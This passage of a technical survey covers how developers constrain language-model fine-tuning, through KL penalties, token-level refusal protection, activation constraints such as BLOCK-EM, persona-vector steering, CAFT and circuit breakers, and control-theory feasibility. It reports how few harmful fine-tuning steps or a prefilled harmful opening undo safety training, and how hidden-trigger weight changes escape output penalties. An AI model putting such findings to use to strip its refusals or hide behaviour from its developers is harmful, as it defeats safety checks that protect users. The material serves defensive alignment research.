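This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) explains as the fact that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, proves it for any rule that turns responses into decisions, including a random one. The event could therefore be that a separate model labels the response harmful, as long as the same labeling rule applies to both models being compared.

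Park uses the inequality to bound how far an AI adviser can depart from its usual recommendation. If the adviser normally picks one of two options 90 percent of the time, lowering that to 50 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats. Lowering it from 99.9 percent to 50 percent requires at least 2.76 nats.

*On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) derives a looser version that is easier to solve for p:

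p ≤ (e + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

In both versions, q appears only inside a logarithm, so making an event much rarer under the reference lowers the limit on p only slowly. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* compares this with the chi-squared divergence, which sums (p(y) − r(y))²/r(y). The highest possible probability of a rare action is roughly proportional to 1/ln(1/q) when the KL divergence is capped, and proportional to √q when the chi-squared divergence is capped. If q falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit on p only halves under the KL cap but falls by a factor of a thousand under the chi-squared cap.

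Other measures do worse than KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets the model move 1 percent of its probability to any response, even one the reference would never give.

For KL, no sharper inequality in terms of p and q alone is possible. The two sides are equal when the trained model raises the probability of every response in the event by one common factor and lowers that of all others by another. The optimum p* does this when the reward is 1 for the event and 0 otherwise. In the example with β = 0.2, raising the probability of the rewarded responses from 1 percent to 60 percent took 2.1 nats of divergence, the minimum for that change. So if the reward favors a bad behavior in this way, an ideal optimizer will make that behavior as likely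 as possible for the divergence it reaches.

The inequality requires KL(p‖r), in that direction, computed over whole responses. If the developer knows only the average divergence over a set of prompts, the inequality still holds for the average values of p and q over that set, because its left-hand side is convex.

### Protecting particular tokens

An ordinary KL penalty penalizes a nat of divergence equally whether it comes from a change in phrasing or from abandoning a refusal. Several methods try to apply the constraint only where safety depends on it.

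The idea of protecting the first few tokens comes from Qi and colleagues. They compared safety-trained models with the models they started from and found the largest KL divergence in the first few tokens of the response. Llama-2-7B without safety training complied with 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests, but with only 2.1 percent when the researchers forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore succeed largely by teaching a model how to begin its responses, and further fine-tuning can easily undo it. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the safety-trained version's compliance from 1.5 percent to 87.9 percent.

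Their remedy multiplies the ordinary gradient for each example token by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + sᵇ)

where s is the factor by which the token's probability has risen since fine-tuning began, and b sets the strength of the protection. They set b to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Every weight starts at 1. Once a token has become ten times likelier, its weight is about 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in positions two to five, and 0.89 after that. Training can thus keep changing the body of the response after it has nearly stopped changing the opening.

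With this change, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 4.6 percent of requests after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The change also made Llama learn less from useful training, reaching 37.4 percent accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems instead of 41.7, but Gemma's accuracy did not drop.

Keeping the opening tokens of a response close to the original model's during fine-tuning also preserves that model's weaknesses. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests 42.1 percent of the time when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues reduced this to 2.8 percent by training the model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This training made the model diverge more from the version without safety training at later positions in harmful answers.

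Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select vocabulary entries instead of positions in the response. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests and looked for tokens that it gave higher probabilities than the version without safety training did. The top 50 included "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these 50 tokens more likely in the version without safety training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5 percent to 0.5 percent, while boosting 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The test shows that these tokens strongly affect whether harmful requests succeed, but it doesn't show that they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that is much more likely to write "cannot" may refuse harmless requests as well.

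The penalty is the KL divergence KL(r‖p) over these tokens alone. It multiplies each reference probability by the token's safety score and rescales the results to sum to 1, but it doesn't apply the scores to the trained model's probabilities. The penalty is therefore generally above zero even before training starts, and it pushes the model toward the highest-scoring tokens instead of just keeping it close to the reference. This may explain why some models ended up safer than they began.

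The method also changes the reference model's input. When a training example contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, the reference model becomes less likely to refuse, which makes it a poor guide. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in a second set of reference probabilities, computed without the user's prompt. They give this second set more weight when the trained model's probabilities are spread across many safety tokens, and less weight late in the response.

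They tested each part by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10 percent of the data. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded as the parts were added one at a time. The original model's rate was 7 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 95 percent.

| Penalty | Success rate of harmful requests | Accuracy on the task |
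|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Plus safety scores | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Plus reference without the prompt | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Plus less of it late in the response | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Changing what the reference model reads made by far the largest improvement on this test, while choosing the tokens, the idea in the paper's title, made the smallest. The complete method also beat Qi and colleagues' method, which let 45.5 percent of harmful requests succeed on the same task. The complete method did less well when the task was mathematics, where 29.5 percent of harmful requests still succeeded.

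### A reference that adapts

A fixed reference can also hold a model back when the best available behavior is far from where the model started. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu et al., 2026) replaces it with a reference that changes with the model's answers. After the trained model answers a prompt, the original model rewrites the answer, changing as little as possible. If the rewritten answer earns a higher reward, training adds a penalty of −η·ln p(rewritten answer), where η is a small coefficient. Otherwise there is no penalty. Good answers are therefore penalized little, even if the original model would have been unlikely to write them.

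Ma and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming. The reward leveled off with an ordinary KL penalty. With no penalty, it rose and then collapsed as the model began to produce incoherent text. With the adaptive reference, it kept rising, and so did the divergence from the original model. They had deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the ordinary penalty began to collapse, and only then tuned the penalty's coefficient, so the conditions of the comparison suited their method.

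A second experiment used a small programming model that initially averaged 25.2 percent on four tests. DAPO, a strong reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the average to 29.3 percent. Training with the adaptive reference raised it to 33.0 percent but took 48 percent longer.

This method protects coherence and task performance more than safety. It doesn't limit divergence from the original model, so the event inequality gives no useful bound relative to that model. It also uses a rewritten answer only if the rewrite gets a higher reward, so a correction that makes an answer safer but lowers its reward has no effect on training.

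### What output penalties leave free

The penalty depends on the weights only through the probabilities it measures, whichever tokens, positions or reference a developer chooses. Any change to the weights that leaves those probabilities the same also leaves the penalty the same. This is why the student networks in Nielsen and colleagues' bird experiment could match their teacher's class probabilities while losing the information about crest color.

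For small changes, a formula in *The Path Not Taken* makes this precise. If training changes the weights by a small vector Δ, the divergence is approximately

½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each combination of weights. If FΔ = 0, the change is free to this order of approximation. A slight version of the residual-stream rotation described earlier is one example.

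The matrix also depends on the prompts over which the developer measures the divergence. A weight change that affects only the model's response to some other prompt, such as one containing a hidden trigger, also has FΔ = 0. The penalty does not prevent the task loss from moving the weights in any of these directions, even if this changes a probe's output.

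## How do activation-level constraints work?

Activation-level constraints act on a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes, during training. Some add a penalty to the loss, like a KL penalty but computed from activations instead of outputs. Others leave the loss unchanged and change the activations while the model processes each training example.

A penalty on a layer's activations can affect only the weights in that layer and the layers before it. For example, the activations at layer 20 depend only on the weights in layers 1 to 20, so a penalty on them has no gradient for the weights in later layers, which train on the task alone. A KL penalty is computed after the last layer, so it has a gradient for the weights in every layer.

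### Staying close to the old activations

The broadest constraint penalizes any change in the activations. LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space", uses the squared distance between the original model's activations and the trained model's. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues applied to language models, the loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ |h − h₀|²

Here h is the trained model's residual-stream vector at one layer and token position, h₀ is the original model's vector at the same place, and the sum runs over every fifth layer and all positions. The rotation of the residual stream described earlier adds nothing to a KL penalty, but it would make this sum large.

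Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) developed the method, LDIFS, for image models in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs. They trained linear probes on its features to test how well it still recognized images from eight other datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the probes' average accuracy by 3.75 points. A penalty on the distance between the old and new weights reduced the drop to 0.85 points, and LDIFS raised accuracy by 1.32 points. All three models classified more than 98 percent of the satellite photographs correctly.

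The LDIFS model's weights moved further than those of the model with the weight penalty, but its features stayed closer to the original model's. Its features also stayed close on the other datasets, even though the LDIFS penalty used only satellite photographs.

Squared distance has the drawback of treating all directions alike. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, changing every coordinate by 0.1 adds about 41 to the squared distance. A single change of 6.4 along one direction adds the same amount, whether that direction represents deception or sentence length. To penalize a harmful change heavily, a developer has to penalize every other change of the same size just as heavily, including those the task needs.

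### Penalizing selected features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalize only a few features that they showed to control misalignment. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted the model to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects.

The method first needs a model that has gone wrong. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned one copy without any constraint and compared it with the original, using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They chose the latents in three stages:

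1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment and averaged each latent's activation. They kept the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They tested each of these by steering. Pushing the original model along a latent's direction should induce misalignment, and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way should repair it. They kept up to 80 latents with the largest combined effect.
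3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining latent and found the strongest setting at which no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. They compared the latents at those settings and kept 20.

The second stage separates latents that cause misalignment from those that change as a side effect of fine-tuning. For example, a latent's activation may rise because the model now writes more about money, and steering with that latent would then have little effect on misalignment.

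The chosen latents form two groups. Those in K⁺ rose as the model became misaligned, and those in K⁻ fell. Training then starts again from the original model with the loss

L = task loss + λ · [ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

where z is a latent's activation in the trained model and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, given the same text. The first sum runs over K⁺ and the second over K⁻, and the penalty is averaged over the tokens of the example answers. It is one-sided because it applies only when a latent moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

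Suppose latents A and B are both in K⁺, and A is above its base value while B is below its own at some token.

| Latent | Base value | Current value | Penalty | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent pushes A down and leaves B alone. A two-sided penalty would add 0.25 for B and push it back up toward 2.0, undoing a change that may have made the model safer. If B were in K⁻, the one-sided penalty would also push it up, because a decrease would then be the dangerous change.

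The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks to zero at the limit, so any steady task gradient pushing past the limit produces a small violation. If the task loss falls by 10 for each unit that A rises, the two gradients balance when 2λ(z − z₀) = 10. With λ = 1,000, A settles 0.005 above its base value. In the experiments, the penalty stayed close to zero throughout training.

The gradient passes from the latents through the frozen autoencoder to the residual stream at layer 20, and from there to the weights of layers 1 to 20. These autoencoders usually replace negative values with zero, so if a K⁻ latent has been pushed well below zero, a small change in the activations leaves it at zero. The penalty then remains positive but has no gradient to bring the latent back.

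With all layers free to train, unconstrained fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 40 percent of the evaluation prompts, which differed from the 44 used for selection. Setting λ to 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent with little incoherence. Setting it to 100,000 reduced misalignment to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. These results are from one pass through the data, and longer training brought misalignment back.

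### Adding the unwanted direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors*. The method adds the direction for a bad trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, with no penalty term in the training loss.

To find the direction for "evil", a developer asks the model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. A judge model checks that the answers fit the prompts. The persona vector e is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones. During fine-tuning, the model computes

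h′ = h + α·e

at a chosen layer and passes h′ to the next one. The strength α is fixed, and the task loss is unchanged.

It may seem odd to make a model more evil in order to keep it from becoming evil. A toy example shows why it can work. Let a be the model's own activation along e, starting at 0, and let s be the amount that steering adds. Suppose the bad training data are easiest to fit when the total is 3, so that the loss is

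½(a + s − 3)²

Without steering, gradient descent raises a to 3, and the trait remains after training. With s = 3, the loss is already zero, so the gradient is zero and a stays at 0. Removing the vector then restores the original value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this explanation and describes the vector as removing the model's need to shift in that direction.

In general, training ends at a = 3 − s. If s is 2, a ends at 1, so a third of the trait remains. If s is 4, training shifts the weights to compensate, and a ends at −1, further from the trait than before training. Kaczér and colleagues describe this second effect.

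The same formula predicts that steering away from the trait during training will leave the model worse than unconstrained training would have, once the vector is removed. With s = −2, for example, a rises to 5. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this happened. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24 percent to about 51 percent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Each condition had only one training run.

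A real network can change in more ways than the toy example. Adding a constant to h doesn't block gradients, so layers before and after the steering can still change. The later layers also train on activations that include the vector, then run without it when the steering is removed.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a harmless task with a harmful side effect. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6 percent to 93 percent, but it also made up more answers to other questions. One explanation is that new facts resemble made-up ones to the model, so training on them teaches it to give answers it has no basis for.

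Adding the hallucination vector at every layer during training kept the rate of made-up answers at its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79 percent. Subtracting the vector from the finished model brought the rate down to the same level, but accuracy fell to 37 percent. When Chen and Arditi used the training-time method with ordinary medical data, which doesn't encourage hallucination or flattery, both traits fell from their original levels to about zero. The toy example also predicts this, because if the data don't push the model toward the trait, the weights change to offset any added vector.

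A persona vector can also affect behavior other than the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest steering left the hallucination score at 77.3 percent but cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 72.3 percent to 4.4 percent. Fine-tuning on this data itself weakened refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from preventing that damage.

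Some side effects were bad. Steering with the sycophancy vector raised the HarmBench success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, although compliance with unsafe prompts on another test fell slightly. Each result comes from a single run, but they show that a vector's label doesn't fully describe its effects.

### Removing the unwanted direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite and deletes the direction while the model trains. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). If v is a direction of length 1, the model replaces each activation h at the chosen layers with

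h′ = h − (v·h)·v

so that nothing along v reaches the next layer. The same projection removes the component along v from the gradient on its way back. Earlier layers therefore get no signal through that point to write more along v, and the next layer can't learn to read it. Later layers can write along v again, which is a reason to repeat the operation at several depths. The developer switches the ablation off after training.

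In the toy example, ablation holds the total at 0 whatever a is, so the loss stays at 4.5 and a has no gradient. Preventative steering supplies what the model needs to fit the bad data, whereas ablation means the model must fit the data some other way or not at all.

CAFT finds candidate directions by comparing the original model with a misaligned fine-tune, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A person then inspects the candidates and picks those that look unrelated to the task. Nadaf notes that ablating the leading principal components without this inspection removed the misalignment but also destroyed the intended skill.

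*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports CAFT's results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers was 4.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.5 percent with the principal-component version of CAFT, and 2.4 percent with the autoencoder version. The share of insecure code, which the model was being trained to write, fell from 93.9 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.8 percent with the principal-component version and 87.3 percent with the autoencoder version.

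Nadaf found a direction without first training a misaligned model. He ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf extracted a small subspace from these differences and projected it out throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 percent.

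The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give, and its adherence score fell from 0.902 to zero. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so an intervention that makes all answers better aligned will lower it automatically. The loss may also be hard to avoid when the task itself is to give reckless advice. When Drake and Eberstadt used a similar ablation with insecure code, misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent and the model kept the coding skill.

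Timing made a large difference. Projecting the same subspace out of a model that had already become misaligned removed only 36 percent of the misalignment. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6 percent, almost the same as the 26.7 percent without the intervention. Even if training can't change a weight matrix along a direction, the matrix's existing weights can still produce output in that direction when its input changes.

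Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had more success with gradients by taking the directions from the weights themselves. Their method, GRASP, first runs an ordinary fine-tune and finds the strongest pattern in each matrix's update, which consists of a direction v that the matrix reads and a direction u that it writes. It then discards that model, starts again and changes each gradient G to

G − (uᵀGv)·uvᵀ

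GRASP eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code experiment and kept insecure code at 92.3 percent. It relies on the unwanted trait, rather than the task, producing the strongest pattern in the update. Because GRASP constrains changes to weights, the model can still use whatever it already represented along the constrained directions.

### Redirecting harmful content

Two methods from 2024 start from examples of harmful text instead of a direction. Both try to make the model's internal processing of such text useless without changing how it processes other text.

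Li, Pan and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, to make models worse at answering questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks. The loss is

L = |h − c·u|² on hazardous text + α·|h − h₀|² on ordinary text

where u is a random direction, fixed before training, and c sets the length of the target vector. The first term moves the activations for every token of hazardous text toward the same meaningless vector, so the later layers no longer get the information they need to answer. The second term is similar to LDIFS and protects the model's other abilities. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they computed the loss at layer 7 and trained only layers 5 to 7. Whether this removes knowledge or only hides it is a separate question.

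Zou, Phan and colleagues dropped the fixed target in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their loss is

L = c₁·max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂·|h − h₀| on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points in the same direction as the old one and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty stops at 90 degrees, so the model can represent harmful content in any direction at least that far from the original. During training, the emphasis shifts from the first term to the second. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-ons to the layers up to 20.

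These losses let developers act on a whole category of content without working out how the model represents it. But their effect depends on the training examples. The activations for harmful text unlike those examples might stay the same, while the activations for harmless text about biology might change.

### Reserving coordinates for chosen features

All these methods rely on features the model already has. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) instead chose where certain features should go. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 coordinates in the residual stream of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, for five subjects: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A subject's coordinates were supposed to take a fixed positive value when the model needed that subject for its answer, and zero otherwise.

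Ye and Cui trained the model in two stages. In the first, they wrote the correct values into the reserved coordinates at every layer so the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped writing the values and added a penalty equal to the average squared difference between the model's own values and the correct ones. They gradually increased the weight of this penalty, and all 3.8 billion of the model's parameters could change.

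The model came to rely on the 16 coordinates, although it could have filled them in correctly and gone on using its old features elsewhere. When Ye and Cui asked for a funny story and forced the animal coordinates on and the dog coordinates off, the model wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When they forced the dog and programming coordinates on, it wrote about a dog learning to code.

The old features became weaker but didn't disappear. Linear probes on the unmodified model detected the five subjects with an average accuracy of 82.3 percent. After training, probes limited to the other 3,056 coordinates still reached 71.9 percent, and 93.2 percent for programming. Ye and Cui attribute the decline to the fact that a second copy of a feature takes up space the model could use for something else. The remaining copies matter more for safety than the decline does, because a developer who switches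 off a reserved coordinate can't assume the information is gone.

Reserving 16 coordinates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 128 raised it to 12.22. The method also needs a label for every training text, and deception is much harder to label than an easy topic like dogs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a built-in module learns some concepts from labels and others without labels during training. Developers can then steer the model with the module's direction for a concept instead of estimating one afterwards. But the same steering strength affects the output more for some concepts than for others, so even a built-in direction needs calibration.

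### Four design choices

The methods differ in which layers they act on, which directions they cover, whether they restrict movement both ways along those directions, and which weights in the layers after the constrained one can adapt.

| Method | Layers | Directions | One-sided or two-sided | Later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIFS | Every fifth | All | Two-sided | Free after the last penalized layer |
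| BLOCK-EM | 20 of 32 | 20 SAE latents | One-sided | Free unless frozen |
| Preventative steering | One or all | One persona vector | Fixed shift one way | Free |
| CAFT | Several | A few chosen directions | Removes both signs | Free |
| RMU | One | All, on chosen text | Two-sided | Frozen |
| Circuit breakers | 10 and 20 | All, on chosen text | One-sided for harmful text | Frozen |
| Reserved coordinates | All | 16 coordinates | Two-sided | Free |

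Constraints seem to work poorly when applied too close to the output. Mukhoti and colleagues found that preserving only the last layer's features did little to prevent forgetting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their procedure at layer 32 and got much weaker results than at layer 20, though their autoencoder for layer 32 came from a slightly different version of the model, which may explain some of the gap.

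Constraining fewer directions leaves the model freer to learn the task, but those directions must be chosen well. In BLOCK-EM, penalizing 20 random latents didn't reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most, selected without the steering tests, reduced it only partly. Misalignment fell sharply once the penalty covered about 13 latents, but penalizing only the three latents added just before that drop had little effect. This suggests that many features contribute to the behavior together.

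The 20 latents chosen in the financial experiment carried over to other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used them while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93 percent, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4 percent.

A one-sided penalty applies only when activations move in the harmful direction, so it depends on knowing which direction that is. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 latents but shuffled them between K⁺ (latents that rise) and K⁻ (latents that fall), the penalty became much less effective. Penalizing only one group was also less effective than penalizing both. A two-sided penalty applies to movement in either direction, so it doesn't require knowing which is harmful, but it also penalizes changes that would make the model safer.

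RMU and circuit breakers leave the layers above the last constrained one untrained, so those layers can't learn new ways to use the activations. Freezing layers 21 to 32 also helped BLOCK-EM. At high values of λ, misalignment fell from 38 percent to 3 percent, while incoherence stayed near its original level. But training still changes layers 1 to 20, and the penalty covers only 20 of roughly 131,000 latents, so these layers could pass the same information on through the others.

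## When can a constraint be met without giving up the task?

A controller can satisfy a limit so far and still be certain to break it later. Control theory has an exact condition for avoiding this, and for a small linear system we can work it out by hand. Language model training is simpler in one respect, because a KL penalty or BLOCK-EM's penalty measures change from the starting model, so the starting model always satisfies it. The hard part is finding a model that satisfies it and has also learned the task.

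### One step and every step

In the two-variable system from earlier, the output y is x1, and the hidden variable follows

x2(k+1) = 1.5·x2(k) − y(k+1)

The controller uses its input u to choose y(k+1). Suppose the state is also limited, so that x2 must stay between −1 and 1. If y must be exactly zero and x2 starts at 0.1, x2 grows by half at each step and breaks the limit at the sixth, when it reaches 1.14. The controller could easily meet either requirement alone, but it can't meet both.

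Suppose instead that y may be anywhere between −e and e. If x2 is between −2e and 2e, the controller can set y(k+1) to half of x2(k), which is within the tolerance. The equation then gives x2(k+1) = x2(k), so the controller can hold x2 constant indefinitely.

If x2 is above 2e, the best the controller can do is to set y to e, which gives

x2(k+1) − 2e = 1.5·(x2(k) − 2e)

The excess over 2e grows by half at every step, and any smaller output makes it grow faster, so x2 eventually passes 1. The same argument with the signs reversed covers values below −2e. Since x2 must also start within its limit, the controller can stay within both limits forever exactly when the starting size of x2 is at most the smaller of 1 and 2e.

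A tolerance of 0.05 is just enough when the starting value is 0.1. A tolerance of 0.04 is too small, but an optimal controller doesn't break the limit until the tenth step, so a nine-step test would not reveal the problem.

The range we have just found for x2 is a control invariant set. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) defines this as a set in which every state has some permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. *Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) notes that a controller can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if the system starts inside an invariant set. The size of the set depends on the dynamics as well as the limits. In the earlier variant of the system, where x2 shrinks by itself while y is zero, any start between −1 and 1 is sustainable even with no tolerance.

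### Planning a few steps ahead

A model predictive controller plans a series of inputs over a fixed horizon, applies the first one, and plans again. Suppose it plans five steps ahead in the two-variable system and must hold y at exactly zero. At the start, x2 is 0.1 and the plan ends with x2 at 0.76, which is allowed. One step later, x2 is 0.15 and any new plan would end with x2 at 1.14, which is over the limit, so the controller has no acceptable plan even though x2 is still far below its limit.

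A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution to its planning problem now guarantees a solution at every later step. In Fink's tutorial, the controller achieves this by requiring every plan to end inside a control invariant set. After it applies the first input, the rest of the old plan is still valid and needs only one more step at the end. By the definition of the set, some allowed input for that step keeps the state in the set. In the example with no tolerance, the only invariant set is x2 = 0, so a controller with this requirement would immediately reject a start of 0.1. Constraining where a plan ends is also standard in the stability theory surveyed in *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000).

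The same reasoning applies when a fixed neural network serves as the model of the plant. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves that a controller starting inside such a set has a feasible plan at every later step. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes finding the set as extremely challenging, and perhaps impossible, for nonlinear systems. A simple substitute is an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain indefinitely. But the controller then works only from states that can reach the equilibrium within the planning horizon, which may be a much smaller region.

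In fine-tuning, the starting model is like an equilibrium because the developer can always stop training or return to it. A limit on how far training can move the model from that starting point can therefore always be met. But a limit that keeps the model close to the starting point may exclude every model that can do the task.

The analogy is weaker when the meaning of an activation changes. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl's textbook *Model Predictive Control* handles systems whose rules change over time by using a sequence of sets. From any state in one set, some input leads into the next. This works if the engineer knows the future rules. A developer training against a probe can't construct the sequence because they don't know how the meaning of the probe's direction will change.

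### Inputs that act late

Some inputs take several steps to affect the constrained quantity. The number of steps is the relative degree, which *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines as the delay before the input appears in the output. In the two-variable system it is 1, because u(k) affects y(k+1).

It is 2 for the position p of a car whose driver controls only changes in its speed v:

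p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

The input at step k first affects the position at step k+2. Suppose each step of braking can reduce a car's speed by at most 1 meter per step. A car moving at 4 meters per step then travels 4, 3, 2 and 1 more meters before it stops, or 10 meters in all. If a wall is 9 meters away, the car satisfies the limit on its position for three more steps and breaks it on the fourth, however hard the driver brakes. To keep the car from hitting the wall, the controller has to limit the car's speed as well as its position.

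Delays of this kind also occur in language models. Steering at layer 10 changes a probe's reading at layer 20 for the same token. Steering at layer 25 can affect that reading only from the next token onward, by changing which token the model writes. When the model trains on fixed texts, steering cannot change the next token it reads, so steering at layer 25 cannot affect the probe's reading at all.

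### Penalties that recover the exact solution

A controller still has to act when no input satisfies every constraint. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl suggest replacing hard constraints with soft ones while the state is infeasible and restoring the hard ones as soon as possible. Ideally, soft constraints would give the same solution as hard ones whenever the hard problem can be solved, but whether they do depends on the shape of the penalty for violating them.

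Suppose the task loss is ½(a − 3)² and the constraint is a ≤ 1, so the constrained solution is a = 1. We can add a penalty with weight ρ that is proportional to either the square of the excess over 1 or the excess itself. Minimizing the total loss gives the following values of a.

| Weight ρ | Squared penalty, ρ·max(0, a − 1)² | Linear penalty, ρ·max(0, a − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1 |
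| 100 | 1.01 | 1 |

The squared penalty never gives exactly 1 at a finite weight, because its slope is zero there while the task loss still falls as a increases. The linear penalty has a slope of ρ just above the limit, so it gives exactly 1 whenever ρ is at least 2. This threshold is the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the task loss would fall if the developer relaxed the limit. A penalty that recovers the constrained solution at a finite weight is called exact.

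Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied such penalties to predictive control. But the multiplier is normally unknown until the problem has been solved. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, report that Kerrigan and Maciejowski calculated a lower bound for the weight by solving a series of linear programs. Wu and Braatz consider that procedure complicated and suggest tuning the weight in practice. Setting the weight very high to be safe has its own risk, since *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear term may be detrimental.

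The weights also determine which limits the controller violates when it can't meet them all. Wu and Braatz point out that a controller solving a softened problem might, for example, keep the temperature in a desired range by demanding more from an actuator than it can physically deliver. They therefore give physical limits larger weights than preferences.

The usual penalties in language model training are not exact. BLOCK-EM's squared penalty allows a small violation. A linear penalty would remove this violation in a convex setting, but a neural network's loss is not convex, and Wu and Braatz's guarantee is for convex quadratic problems. The KL divergence also has zero slope at the reference model, so any pressure from the task moves the model at least slightly away from it.

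### The price of a rare response

Suppose a developer sets a budget for the KL divergence from the reference model and refuses to exceed it. The event inequality from the section on output penalties then gives a minimum price for any new behavior. If the reference gives a response one time in a million, raising its probability to 90 percent costs at least about 12.1 nats on that prompt:

0.9·ln(0.9 / 0.000001) + 0.1·ln(0.1 / 0.999999) ≈ 12.1

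The price is lower for behavior that the reference already shows more often.

| Probability under the reference | Minimum cost of raising it to 90% (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 |
| One in a million | 12.1 |

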